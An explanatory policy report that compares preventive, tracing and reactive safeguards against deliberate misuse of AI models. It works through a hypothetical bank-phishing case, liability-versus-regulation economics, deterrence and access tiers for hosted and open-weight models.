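# Ex-ante versus ex-post safeguards against misuse of AI models

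## What counts as a safeguard before misuse, and what as one after it?

Companies and governments can act against the misuse of AI models before it happens or once it has begun. Ex-ante safeguards (Latin for "from before") are in place before anyone does harm and aim to prevent the harmful act or make it harder. Examples include checking who a company's customers are and blocking requests for malware. Ex-post measures ("from after") respond once misuse has begun or has done damage, for example through an account ban, a prosecution, a lawsuit or a repair. States use both for driving when they license drivers beforehand and punish dangerous driving afterwards. The distinction is less clear for AI models, mainly because some measures, such as hidden marks in generated text, must be in place before misuse but only help after it has begun.

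Misuse means the intentional use of an AI model to cause harm. This closely follows the definition in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023), which excludes accidents and incompetent use. An accountant who asks a chatbot for fake invoices is misusing it, but one who files its wrong figures by mistake is not. Harm that comes from a model's own unwanted behaviour, without any user intending it, is also a separate problem. Anderljung and Hazell acknowledge that what counts as harmful is partly political. Their examples include a government using face recognition to persecute a minority, which that government would probably not call misuse. They mostly keep to cases that large parts of society would see as harmful, and fraud is clearly one.

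### The misuse chain

Anderljung and Hazell describe misuse as a sequence of steps, which they call the misuse chain. Someone gains the capabilities needed to do harm and uses them. The use then causes harm, for instance because people see a fake image and believe it. Afterwards, others react. Each step is a chance to intervene.

At the start of the chain, developers and governments can modify capabilities, which means changing what models can do, who may use them and for what. OpenAI removed violent and sexual images from the training data of DALL-E 2, an image generator, to make the model worse at producing them. A provider can also run a know-your-customer check, which verifies who a customer is before service begins, or install a request filter, an automated classifier that blocks prompts or outputs it flags as harmful. Misuse can also depend on capabilities outside AI. A list of toxic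 molecules can't hurt anyone unless someone makes one of them, so companies that synthesise chemicals to order can screen the orders.

Safeguards applied after misuse aim to reduce the harm. A social media platform can take down a fake image before many people see it, or label it as AI-generated. An email service can divert a fraudulent message.

The last step is the response, which covers punishment, compensation and changes to the rules. In 2019 a Harvard student used GPT-2, an early language model, to send 1,001 comments to a public consultation in Idaho on the state's Medicaid programme. Officials took the comments seriously until the student disclosed their source. Partly in response, the US government's portal for comments on federal rules added CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to keep out bots. This response to one misuse also became a safeguard against later ones. A response can also come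 before any damage is done. Anderljung and Hazell point out that an incompetent assassin can still be charged with attempted murder.

Early safeguards tend to burden honest users too, because nobody yet knows how an output will be used. This burden is the main argument for relying on later safeguards where they work.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the chain more finely, into development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. Separating the last two is useful because a measure can come too late to stop the initial harm but still prevent the worst of its consequences. In the paper's example, a criminal sends spear-phishing messages (scam messages tailored to one recipient) to an arms manufacturer's staff and gets into its files, which is the initial harm. The impact comes later, when he sells the files to a foreign state that copies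 a weapon. If the company had planted false documents on its servers, the theft would still have succeeded, but the buyer would have gained much less.

### When a measure is installed and when it works

Every measure has two dates, when someone installs it and when it takes effect, so its place in the chain does not settle whether it is ex ante or ex post. For a request filter, both dates fall before the harm. The dates are far apart for a watermark, a hidden statistical or visual pattern that a detector can recognise in generated content. The provider has to build the watermark into the system before anyone generates the content, but it has no effect until someone finds a suspicious text or image and runs the detector.

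Writers classify watermarks differently for this reason. Anderljung and Hazell put them at the capabilities stage, as something that "amends" the misuse, which can still go ahead but leaves traces that make the later steps easier. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) sorts technical safeguards into training, deployment and post-deployment monitoring, and puts watermarks under monitoring. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) does the same with identifiable patterns in a model's outputs. Clifford, in *Preventing AI Misuse*, leaves watermarks out of his list of preventive techniques on the ground that they mitigate harm that misuse has already caused. The disagreement is mostly about which date to sort by, but it matters in practice. A provider that treats logs as an after-the-fact safeguard, and starts keeping them when the first complaint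 arrives, has no log of the act the complaint is about.

Punishment also operates both before and after misuse. A court passes sentence after the act, but Bernardi and colleagues note that the threat of a sentence has its main effect earlier, when a would-be offender considers the consequences. The threat can deter only if the law already exists and the offender thinks that getting caught is a real possibility.

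Bans are also hard to classify. Anderljung and Hazell list loss of access among restrictions at the capabilities stage, while their shorter summary, *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, puts it next to legal punishment at the end of the chain. Both placements make sense, since a ban comes after one scam and before the next. The simplest rule is to classify a measure by what triggers it. Misuse, or an attempt at it, triggers a ban, so a ban is an ex-post measure even if most of its benefit lies in the future.

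Sorting by both dates gives three groups:

- **Preventive measures** are in place before misuse and work before it or at the moment of the attempt. Access limits and request filters are the main ones.
- **Tracing measures** are in place before misuse and pay off after it. These are chiefly content marks and logs.
- **Reactive measures** begin after misuse or an attempt. They include bans, prosecution, damages and the withdrawal of a model from service.

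Developers rely heavily on early safeguards where the stakes are highest. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (August 2026) covers threats such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. It describes five current practices, all set up before any attack: filtering the training data, further training to shape the model's behaviour, monitoring, access control, and tests before release. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a taxonomy of responses to real AI incidents, covers reactive measures, with separate categories for court and police action, financial remedies and access management. Those incidents include more than misuse, so the categories show that such responses occur but give little indication of how often they follow a deliberate act.

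### Hosted and open-weight models

How many of these measures are available depends on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on servers that its provider controls. Users reach it through a website or a programming interface and never hold its weights, the numerical parameters that determine what it produces. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, then run and alter the model without the developer's involvement. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts open-weight models only 3 to 12 months behind the best models, depending on the capability.

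Every request to a hosted model passes through the provider's machines, so the provider can refuse it, record it or cut off the person who sent it. A user who runs an open-weight model at home sends the developer nothing, and can also remove the safeguards the developer built in. Anderljung and Hazell recount that users of early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion could switch off its safety filter by deleting a few lines of code. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes an open-weight release as having "no undo button". The developer cannot take the model back, because copies are already on other people's computers.

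| Measure | When it works | Hosted model | Open-weight model on the user's own machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access limits | At sign-up, or when a user asks for a restricted capability | Available | Not available after release |
| Request filters | At each request | Available | Users can remove them |
| Content marks | When someone examines the content | Available | Possible, but skilled users can often remove them |
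| Logs | When someone investigates | Available | The developer has none |
| Account bans | Before the user's next attempt | Available | There is no account to close |
| Prosecution and damages | After the act, and earlier as a threat | Available | Available, if someone can identify the offender |
| Withdrawal of the model | Before all later use | Available | Existing copies remain |

The same weights can be run by a host or by the user, though. A company that offers an open-weight model from its own servers sees the prompts and can filter them, whatever the original developer does. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* accordingly separates developers from "inference providers", which host and run models, and from deployers, which serve models or applications to end users. But customers whom such a host turns away can download the weights and run the model themselves.

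Responsibility for safeguards is spread across several parties, from the model's developer to the courts. The developer decides what the model learns and usually what it refuses. The host, which may be the developer or a cloud company, controls the machines and can check who rents them. A business that deploys the model knows its own end users, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that filters and end-user monitoring may be relevant to such businesses too. Platforms and email services see the content when it reaches other people. The police can demand records and look for the person behind an account, but only a court can convict that person or order them to pay.

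### One scam, from sign-up to trial

An invented case shows how these measures depend on one another. A fraudster wants to pose as a bank and write to 2,000 of its customers, making each message sound genuine with a detail such as the customer's local branch. He signs up for a marketing tool from a small business. The tool sends his requests to a model hosted by its developer on a cloud company's servers.

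The business could ask for proof of identity at sign-up and compare the name with a list of known scammers. A first offender won't be on that list, and a stolen passport may get past the check. Even then, the account will have a name, a document and a payment method attached to it, which several later steps need.

Next he asks for a friendly message from a bank that invites the customer to confirm a payment. Anderljung and Hazell single out spear phishing as a hard case for request filters because the text looks so much like a legitimate marketing email, and a filter strict enough to stop it would hinder honest firms. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes a system that first sorts the model's output into a risk category and then checks whether the user has the verification that category requires. The system could then give the text to a security company that writes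 mock scams to train bank staff, and refuse it to an unverified account. The classifier still has to recognise the message as risky, so the paper's title overstates what the system can do in this case. But in this design, the filter cannot work without an earlier identity check.

Repetition also helps, because 300 such messages in an afternoon, each for a different named customer, are suspicious even if a single one is not. Somebody has to keep a record across requests to notice this. The small business is probably better placed to do so than the developer, who may see the business only as one customer sending a lot of mixed traffic. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, providers may scan for patterns of misuse, flag high-risk users, and then warn them, restrict their access or ban them. A ban after message 300 comes too late for the first 300 customers but protects the other 1,700,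 unless the fraudster opens a new account. How easily he can do that depends again on the check at sign-up.

To deliver the messages he already has, he needs the customers' addresses, which the bank can guard better, and sender accounts that look real. The email service can compare each sender with the recipient's contacts and flag an address that is almost identical to a familiar one. This defence requires nothing from the AI companies and works equally well on scams written by humans, which is one reason Anderljung and Hazell suspect that the most effective measures against spear phishing apply at this stage. A watermark would add little here. The email service could use it to detect that a model wrote the text, but many honest companies write their emails with the same model.

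Some customers answer and give away their card details. US law lets cardholders dispute unauthorised charges above $50, which limits what the victims lose and gives banks a reason to spend money on security. So some of the harm can be repaired before anyone knows who the fraudster is.

The police start with a message and a complaint, and have to find out who was responsible. One way is to trace the message through the AI system. A watermark, or a match with the stored outputs, would link the text to the model. The log would link the output to an account at the marketing business, and the identity check would link the account to a person. The police would need a warrant for these records, and the trace fails if any of them is missing or false. Without logs nobody can find the account, and a false identity leads to the wrong person. The other way is to follow the stolen money, which requires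 no AI records and may well be quicker in an ordinary fraud.

At trial, the prosecution has to show intent, and the logs could help. A request for a message "the customer will believe is from the bank" is good evidence of intent, provided that the prosecution can also show who typed it. The court can punish the fraudster for attempting to deceive even the customers who never replied. It can order him to repay the others, which helps them only if he still has the money. The developer could withdraw the model, but doing so over one scam would deprive every honest user of it.

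If the fraudster had run an open-weight model on his own laptop, there would have been no account, no filter on his requests, no log and no ban. The email service, the bank and the money trail would remain. One difficulty for policymakers, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), is that generated content is hard to trace to the person who made it, and even harder to trace when the model's weights are public.

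## When is prevention better than punishment and repair?

A request filter or an identity check burdens every customer, although nearly all of them mean no harm. Punishment and damages fall only on people who did something wrong, but they come after the victim has been harmed. Economists studied this choice long before AI, mostly for accidents. For example, a state can tell a factory how to store its chemicals, or it can let the factory decide and make the owner pay for any leak.

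*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) argues that the choice between safety rules and liability (the duty to pay for harm one has caused) should depend on four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether the party creating it could pay for the harm, how likely that party is to escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. For ordinary accidents, these factors mostly favour liability. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) gives the example of a man who chops down a tree in his garden and hits the neighbour's garage. He knows more about the tree than any official could, he can probably afford the repair, and he is easy to identify. Liability also costs less to run, because courts act only after damage occurs, whereas inspectors would have to visit thousands of gardens where there would have been no accident.

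Punishment and repair work less well for harms like nuclear accidents and asbestos exposure. The damage can exceed everything the company owns, so the company can't pay for all of it. A patient with lung cancer may never learn whether the cause was his workplace, X-rays or bad luck. And when harm is spread thinly over many people, each victim may lose too little to make suing worthwhile.

The case of AI developers is mixed. A developer knows its own model and customers better than a government ministry does, which favours liability. But a model that helped someone release a dangerous pathogen could cause more damage than any company can pay for, and victims of AI-written scams can seldom show which model was used. Both problems favour prevention. Where misuse is rare, liability is probably cheaper to run, because customer checks cost money every day, while lawsuits cost money only after harm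 occurs.

### Liability and safety rules in a simple model

Shavell puts the first three considerations into a small model and discusses running costs separately. A party spends x on care, and an accident that would do harm h occurs with probability p(x). This probability falls as x rises, but each extra dollar reduces it by less than the one before. The socially best level of care minimizes the sum of spending on care and expected harm, x + p(x)·h.

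Under liability the party minimises a different sum:

x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)

Here q is the chance that somebody sues after the harm, and y is what the party owns. The formula uses min(h, y), the smaller of the two, because a party can't pay more than it owns. Lawyers call a party judgment-proof when it can't pay for the harm it has caused. If a suit is certain and the party can pay in full, its sum is the same as society's and it takes the right amount of care without any regulator; otherwise it takes too little. Even then, more dangerous parties take more care than less dangerous ones, at least until h exceeds y, because each party knows its own h.

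The regulator doesn't know how much harm each party could cause, only how harm varies across the whole group. He therefore sets one standard for everybody, and the best one requires the level of care that suits the average harm. Parties that could do little harm then spend too much on care, and the most dangerous ones spend too little.

Suppose two kinds of AI developer are equally common, and the "accident" is that someone misuses a developer's model to do harm. If a developer spends x million dollars on safeguards, the probability of such misuse is p(x) = 1/(2 + x). A developer that spends nothing has a one in two chance of misuse, and one that spends $8 million has a one in ten chance. For one kind of developer, perhaps the maker of a tool for drawing logos, the harm would be $4 million. For the other, whose model can write working malware, it would be $196 million.

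The sum x + h/(2 + x) is smallest at x = √h − 2, so the maker of the logo tool should spend nothing and the other developer should spend 12. The average harm is 100, which gives a uniform standard of 8. If developers are liable and have ample assets, each replaces h with q·h and spends √(q·h) − 2, or nothing if that is negative.

| Arrangement | Developer with h = 4: care, total cost | Developer with h = 196: care, total cost | Average cost |
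|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0, 2 | 12, 26 | 14 |
| Uniform standard | 8, 8.4 | 8, 27.6 | 18 |
| Liability, q = 0.25 | 0, 2 | 5, 33 | 17.5 |
| Liability, q = 0.04 | 0, 2 | 0.8, 70.8 | 36.4 |

Liability does slightly better than the standard when one harm in four leads to a suit, and much worse when only one in 25 does. The two are equal when the share of harms that lead to a suit, q, is about 0.23. Most of the waste under the standard comes from the harmless developer, which spends 8 to avoid a loss of at most 4. Under liability, all of the waste comes from the dangerous developer.

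A shortage of assets has the same effect as a low chance of being sued. A developer that is certain to be sued but owns only 49 will behave exactly like a rich one with q = 0.25, since the dangerous developer expects to pay 49 after a misuse in both cases. The two problems also multiply, so with q = 0.25 and assets of 49, the average cost rises to 29.75.

Courts could try to correct for harms that don't lead to a suit by raising damages to h/q, the harm divided by the chance of suit. At q = 0.04, the dangerous developer would then owe 4,900 for a harm of 196. It would take ideal care if it had assets of at least 4,900. Raising damages can therefore make up for a low chance of suit only up to the value of the defendant's assets.

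Regulation and liability don't exclude each other, and Shavell finds that society should often use both. His results are roughly these:

- Regulation alone is best when q or y is very low, because the threat of a suit then adds nothing to the standard.
- Liability alone is best when a suit is certain and every party can pay in full.
- In between, the combination is best, with a standard lower than the regulator would set without liability.

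When liability also applies, the regulatory standard can be lower because it only has to deal with parties that liability leaves too careless. More dangerous parties will exceed the standard to protect themselves from suits. If one has to choose between regulation and liability, the case for regulation is stronger the more alike the parties are, since a uniform standard then fits most of them.

Combining a standard with liability gains nothing in the two-developer example. At q = 0.25, a standard below 5 only burdens the developer that should spend nothing, and one above 5 makes the threat of suits irrelevant. Adding a third, equally common developer with h = 36 changes this. Liability alone at q = 0.25 then costs 16 on average, and the best standard alone costs 15.7. Combining liability with a standard of about 2.5 lowers the cost slightly, to 15.6, because the standard pushes the middle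 developer towards the right level of care while liability still gives the dangerous one a reason to do more.

In Shavell's own example, the harms that parties could cause are spread evenly from $10,000 to $100,000. Without liability, the best regulatory standard requires $86.12 of care. If parties have assets of $80,000 and face a 90% chance of suit, the best standard falls to $70, and only parties that could do less than about $13,000 of harm have to change what they do. With assets of $70,000 and a 65% chance of suit, the best standard is $76. With assets of $60,000 and a 50% chance, it is back at $86.12 and liability contributes nothing. For many misuses of AI models, the chance that the victim finds the right defendant is probably below 50%.

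The assumption that parties know their own risks best can also fail. In an extension of the model, only the regulator can see part of the harm. For example, an intelligence service may know which groups are looking for a nerve agent but be unable to tell the developer. Parties that underestimate the hidden harm take too little care, even if they are certain to be sued. Shavell gives an example in which parties have $80,000 of assets and a 90% chance of being sued. The best standard alongside liability is then zero if the hidden harm is $0, $70 if it is $10,000, and $81 if it is $20,000. A regulator with secret knowledge of a threat therefore has reason to set stricter rules if the threat is serious and no rules if it is slight.

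### What changes when someone means to do harm

In this model, nobody wants the accident. That fits an AI developer well enough, since it gains nothing when a customer uses its AI for fraud and may only have spent too little on prevention. But the fraudster profits from harming the victim and isn't choosing how careful to be, so the model doesn't fit him.

The usual starting point for deliberate wrongdoing is Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968. It treats the offender as someone who weighs costs and benefits. If he is indifferent to risk as such, he holds back only when the chance of punishment times its size exceeds his gain:

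chance of punishment × size of punishment > gain

If a scam brings in $5,000 and one scammer in a hundred goes to court, a punishment would have to be as bad for the scammer as losing $500,000 to deter him. But a scammer who owns $20,000 can lose only that much to a fine, so at odds of one in a hundred, the fine costs him $200 on average. Prison can add to the punishment, but courts cannot raise sentences without limit. Nor will the threat of punishment deter someone who expects to die in his own attack.

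Offenders who enjoy risk respond more to the chance of a conviction than to the severity of the sentence. If a government halved the number of detectives to save money and doubled sentences to compensate, it would therefore deter these offenders less, even if the chance of conviction multiplied by the sentence stayed the same. Deterrence also depends on the offender's own estimate of that chance. Later evidence will have to show whether threats of punishment have deterred misuse of AI in practice.

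Accidents and deliberate harm also call for different penalties. If the expected payment equals the harm, people can go ahead whenever their gain is larger. This is sensible for a delivery company whose vans occasionally scrape a parked car, since the deliveries are worth more than the damage. Few people would accept it for blackmail, where the aim is to stop the act altogether. The expected punishment for blackmail therefore has to exceed the offender's gain, even if that gain is larger than the victim's loss.

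Becker's condition also shows how early safeguards and later punishment can work together. A filter that makes the scam slower or less convincing reduces the gain, and an identity check at sign-up raises the chance of punishment. If the check raises that chance from 1% to 3%, the punishment needed to deter the $5,000 scam falls from $500,000 to about $167,000. That is still far more than most scammers own, so it's better to use both the filter and the check, and better still to stop the scam at the bank.

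### What prevention costs honest users

In Shavell's model, the party that takes care bears the cost, but many AI safeguards burden honest users whose requests are refused. Anderljung and Hazell call this the misuse-use tradeoff and propose judging a safeguard by the product of two ratios.

The value ratio is the total harm of misuses divided by the total value of uses. Each total is the number of cases times the average harm or value per case. The targetedness ratio measures how selectively the safeguard affects misuse. It is the product of two ratios: the share of misuses the safeguard catches divided by the share of honest uses it catches, and its average effect on those misuses divided by its average effect on those honest uses.

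Suppose a model is misused once per 100,000 uses, and each misuse does 10,000 times as much harm as an ordinary use does good. The value ratio is 10,000/100,000, or 0.1. A request filter blocks 90% of the misuses and 0.5% of the honest uses, so the targetedness ratio is 90/0.5 = 180. The product of the two ratios is 0.1 × 180 = 18.

The 18 is the ratio of harm prevented to value lost. If an ordinary use is worth 1, then in 100,000 uses the filter loses 500 in value by blocking 500 honest uses, and on average it prevents 90% of a harm of 10,000, or 9,000. Any product above 1 means that the safeguard prevents more harm than the value it destroys, before counting the cost of building and running it.

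Anderljung and Hazell's verbal definition of targetedness inverts this ratio. It divides the percentage loss of use value by the percentage reduction in harm, which would give 0.5/90 in the example and make a good filter look terrible. Their formula, and their remark that a more targeted safeguard is better, both require dividing the reduction in harm by the loss of use value.

The filter in the example looks much worse from a user's point of view, because it stops more than 500 honest requests for every misuse it catches. Whether that's tolerable depends almost entirely on how harmful the misuse is. If each misuse did only 100 times as much harm as an honest use does good, as with some kinds of spam, the same filter would score 0.18 and destroy more than five times as much value as it saved.

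The result is just as sensitive to what misusers do next. If nine in ten blocked misusers rephrase the request or switch to another model, the safeguard's effect on the misuses it catches falls to a tenth, and 18 becomes 1.8. Honest users can rephrase too, which reduces the harm of wrongly blocking them. Nobody has good figures for most of these quantities, and the harm of a rare catastrophe is the hardest to estimate. The formula is probably most useful for finding out which guess a decision depends on.

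Prevention can also benefit honest users. Anderljung and Hazell cite an estimate by researchers at Microsoft and Google that people would see 300 times as much spam if companies did not invest in blocking it. That would make email much less useful to everybody. But if fear of misuse keeps academics from using the best models, society loses some of its ability to find flaws in them.

Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer to act late in the misuse chain because more information is available by then. When a model provider sees a question about the most effective ways to break into a network, it may come from a criminal or from the network's own security team. Later, there may be evidence of what else the person asked for and what they did with the answer. A measure that can use such evidence will usually have a better targetedness ratio. Anderljung and Hazell note that police forces work in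 much the same way, mostly looking for people who have committed crimes.

They name three circumstances that strengthen the case for restricting capabilities rather than relying on later measures. Later measures may be too weak, as with nuclear weapons, which are very hard to defend against, and no state wants to answer one nuclear strike with another. The harm may be very large, either compared with the benefits or in absolute terms. Or a restriction may be available that barely affects legitimate use. Their abstract joins the three with "and", which suggests that all are required, while the body of the paper treats each as making a restriction more likely to be justified. The
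second reading seems better, since DeepNude, an app for removing the clothes from pictures of women, had so little legitimate use that even a poorly targeted ban would have blocked almost none.

Anderljung and Hazell's chemical example meets all three conditions fairly well. MegaSyn, a program that designs drug molecules, normally penalises toxic ones. In 2021 two researchers reversed the penalty, and within hours the program had produced over 40,000 toxic molecules on a 2015 MacBook, some with a higher predicted lethality than the nerve agent VX. Protecting a whole population against new poisons is nearly impossible, and punishment would come after the deaths. A hosted version could refuse to output molecules above a certain toxicity and let approved researchers apply for an exception, which would not affect most drug designers. Anderljung and Hazell concede that determined people could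 train their own model, since MegaSyn's makers used public data and software, and think controls on chemical ingredients and synthesis probably matter more.

### When the damage is permanent

Relying on punishment and repair makes sense only if someone can still repair the harm afterwards, or at least stop it. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study a case where this may not be possible. In their model, an economy can move sector by sector from an old technology to a faster-growing new one. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. Society grows more confident that this won't happen with every year that passes without a disaster. If one does happen, some sectors that have adopted the new technology can't return to the old one.

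A sector should switch to the new technology only when the yearly gain exceeds the expected loss, which is the chance that the disaster arrives that year, times the chance that the sector can't reverse its choice, times the present value of what it would then lose. The argument for waiting depends entirely on irreversibility, because if every sector could always go back, the expected loss would be zero and each should switch as soon as the new technology was better.

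In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, the chance of a disaster is 20% at the start, and if one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. Half of the adopting sectors can't return to the old technology, and the damage is one to five times a sector's output. Adoption should then take about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8%. The faster-growing technology should spread more slowly because the damage from misuse grows with its capabilities, while a delay does little harm when growth is fast. If the damage is smaller than the sector's output, the faster-growing technology should instead spread more quickly. Acemoglu and Lensman stress how uncertain such parameters are, so these adoption times shouldn't be read as a timetable.

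Acemoglu and Lensman set aside taxes levied after a disaster, partly because a threat to impose them may not be believable. After a disaster, every firm that can leave the technology has left and the rest are stuck, so the tax would change nobody's behaviour. They favour early measures, such as a tax on use or a temporary ban in the sectors where misuse would do most damage. But misuse of a general-purpose model is hard to confine to a sector. A model licensed for schools can be used to write a scam as easily as one licensed for banks, so limits on particular capabilities or users seem more suitable than limits on industries. Acemoglu and Lensman also say that faster adoption may become optimal if regulation can prevent misuse, in which case good safeguards would be a reason to release more models sooner.

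The model assumes that society learns about the danger just by waiting. If society learns mainly from use, it learns little by waiting, and a small trial looks better. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles analyse such trials in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023). In their model, a developer decides how novel to make an algorithm, and more novelty means more benefit but also more uncertainty about harm to other people. The developer can release the algorithm to everyone or first test it on a few users, which reveals the harm.

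In this version, official approval alone isn't enough, because the developer bears only a small share of any harm the regulator lets through and so still chooses too risky a design. Unlimited liability solves the problem, but liability capped at the developer's revenue doesn't, since a developer that skips the test and causes a catastrophe loses no more than that revenue. Compulsory testing combined with capped liability comes close to the best possible result. Once the test has revealed the harm, even capped liability can take away all the revenue from a harmful product, so the developer has no reason to sell it. The drawback is some delay for algorithms that were safe to release at once.

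A rewritten version, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), concludes instead that compulsory testing followed by official approval is optimal and that liability can fail. It now assumes that the developer doesn't choose the model's novelty, that testing leaves some uncertainty, and that developers may be more optimistic than the rest of society. A developer that sincerely believes its model is harmless doesn't expect to pay damages, so liability doesn't restrain it. A tax before release would have to correct for this optimism, but the regulator can't observe it, and developers would pretend to be more pessimistic than they are to pay less tax. A limit on the number of users works whatever the developer believes. The case for acting early is stronger if the harm might exceed the cap on liability.

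The two versions contradict each other less than they seem to. Guerreiro and colleagues themselves say that liability works well when developers know much more than regulators, the two sides roughly agree about the risk, and courts can enforce damages. Approval becomes more attractive as disagreement grows or as harm becomes harder to measure and trace to a particular model. However, they measure welfare by society's beliefs and assume that developers are never the more pessimistic side. If officials exaggerate the danger, approval will block useful models, but under these assumptions that would not count as a mistake.

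Small trials are also likely to miss rare misuse. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, the restricted release of the model Claude Mythos that the AI company Anthropic announced in April 2026, as a real case of a developer limiting access to learn about risks. But if misuse occurs once per 100,000 uses, a trial with 10,000 uses has only about a 10% chance of including any misuse, and even less if the company picks testers for their honesty. Trials can show what a model is able to do, but they reveal much less about who will abuse it. Red-teaming, in which hired experts try to make a model do harm, is better suited to discovering misuse. Guerreiro and colleagues mention it but leave it out of their formal analysis for simplicity.

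The two-stage analysis also covers releases that nobody can reverse. In that case there is no second stage, and the regulator has to permit or forbid the release based on expected harm alone. Open-weight models are very close to this case, so a developer that wants to learn from a limited trial has to run it before publishing the weights.

### The case for relying mainly on liability

Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023), in *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, criticise the European Union's draft AI Act for relying on rules set in advance. The draft sorted AI systems by risk and imposed duties on firms before the systems reached the market. They argue that a general-purpose model has so many possible harmful outputs that rule-makers can't work backwards from each one to a suitable precaution. They also expect firms to learn to satisfy the rules on paper. In their view, a duty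 to correct unlawful results quickly and pay for them leaves the firm to find out what went wrong, and covers uses nobody had thought of when the law was written.

Their proposal divides liability according to the cause of the problem and the kind of system. For example, a car park might read number plates with an AI system it bought once and rarely updates. If the country changes its plate design, the developer should supply an update. If someone gets in with a fake plate, the car park should bear the loss because it is better placed to guard against cheats. For a chatbot that keeps changing with new data, the developer and deployer should share responsibility for attacks by users and for correcting unlawful results. The developer should not be able to pass the duty to correct results to deployers or users by contract.

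Liability after the fact has advantages for everyday misuse. Courts can judge a scam or a fake photograph once they know what happened, and companies that pay for failures have a reason to improve their safeguards beyond any legal minimum. But Kretschmer and colleagues warn that too much liability for developers would favour large firms, which can carry the legal risk more easily. They also say that society may still ban some systems in advance, where the risk resembles that of nuclear technology.

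The proposal is weakest against deliberate harm when the model is open. It would place liability first on the deployer, meaning whoever adapts the model for a particular purpose. That makes sense for a company building a product. But when a criminal runs an open-weight model himself, he is the deployer, and the victim is left with a claim against someone who may never be found and may own nothing.

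Compulsory insurance could help when defendants can't pay full damages, at least if they are companies. Guerreiro and colleagues include it among the early measures that work better than damages alone when liability is capped. Insurers also have a reason to find out how dangerous each developer is, which Shavell's regulator can't do. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which considers insurance for the most advanced AI models, points out that insurers have no reason to prevent harm their clients would never have to pay for, so the scope of liability limits what they can regulate. The paper also notes that liability insurance tends to make people more careless than insurance against their own losses does, because people hurt in their own accidents suffer in ways that no payout can make good. A developer fully insured against claims by victims of misuse doesn't suffer in this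 way, so it has less reason to take care unless its insurer inspects its safeguards and charges more when they are poor.

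## Does limiting who may use a model, and for what, prevent misuse?

A company that hosts a model can refuse a risky request from everybody, or it can first check who is asking. In computer security and biology, OpenAI and Anthropic increasingly check, using access tiers that give some verified users extra capabilities or fewer refusals. Such limits keep many dangerous answers away from casual users. It is much harder to say how often they stop a determined attacker, because the companies mostly publish how many requests their models refuse, which doesn't measure how many attacks were prevented.

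### How identity decides which filters apply

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who points GPT-5.5 to the public notice of a known flaw in React, a toolkit for building websites, and asks for working code that exploits it. If the account is ordinary, a filter flags the chat, or the model offers something safer, such as a tool that checks for vulnerable versions. If OpenAI has approved the account for security work, the same model writes the attack code and a dummy server to try it on, but still declines to run the code against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a variant for users who have passed stricter checks, sets up the live attack too.

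A security team and a criminal would type the same request to test a website, so the provider can tell them apart only by finding out who they are and whether they have permission to test it.

Anthropic faces the same problem with Claude Fable 5, a model it released to the public in June 2026. Anthropic trains the model's request filters to tell four kinds of cybersecurity request apart:

| Kind of request | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
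|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Simulated break-ins, writing attack code | Block until Anthropic has better checks on users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Secure coding, installing patches, studying logs | Allow, apart from errors |

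A user's identity matters most for high-risk dual use, because security professionals and criminals both do such work every day. Anthropic also blocks many requests that it would prefer to allow. It calls this the safety margin, and it made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. These filters wouldn't apply to the fraudster who posed as a bank, because they don't cover scams that involve no malware.

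Only some safeguards can vary from one user to the next. A developer can filter the training data so that the model never learns how to grow a dangerous virus, for example, but then even a fully credentialed vaccine researcher gets a model without that knowledge. Training a model to refuse has a similar drawback. The refusals become part of its weights, so the developer has to train a second version for trusted users. A request filter is a separate program, so the provider can switch it off for individual accounts.

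According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, Anthropic has offered the same underlying model under two names, Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anyone can use Fable 5, which has its filters on. Anthropic gave approved security partners, the US government and selected biology researchers access to Mythos 5, which has some safeguards lifted. Users had to accept that Anthropic keeps their traffic for 30 days.

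### What filters catch and what they stop by mistake

The filter in the earlier example catches 90% of malicious requests and wrongly stops 0.5% of honest ones. If 10 requests in 1,000,000 are malicious, it catches 9 of them and stops about 5,000 honest ones. Even a filter that caught all 10 and wrongly stopped a tenth as many honest requests would stop 50 honest requests for every malicious one. A provider can reasonably refuse a request on such evidence, but it can't reasonably ban the person who sent it.

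Verifying users' identities can reduce wrong blocks, but it can also let more malicious requests through. Suppose that 4,000 of the 5,000 wrong blocks fall on security professionals, and that the provider verifies all of these professionals and turns the filter off for their accounts. Wrong blocks drop to 1,000. But if one of the ten malicious requests comes from a verified account, the filter catches about 8 instead of 9.

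Whether the exemption is worthwhile depends on how much harm misuse does. In the earlier example, one misuse did 10,000 times as much harm as an ordinary use did good, so the exemption gains 4,000 and loses 0.9 × 10,000 = 9,000. It would do more good than harm only if fewer than about one in 22 malicious requests came from a verified account. Access tiers replace the filter's mistakes with those of whoever vets the applicants, so the vetting has to be good when misuse would be very harmful.

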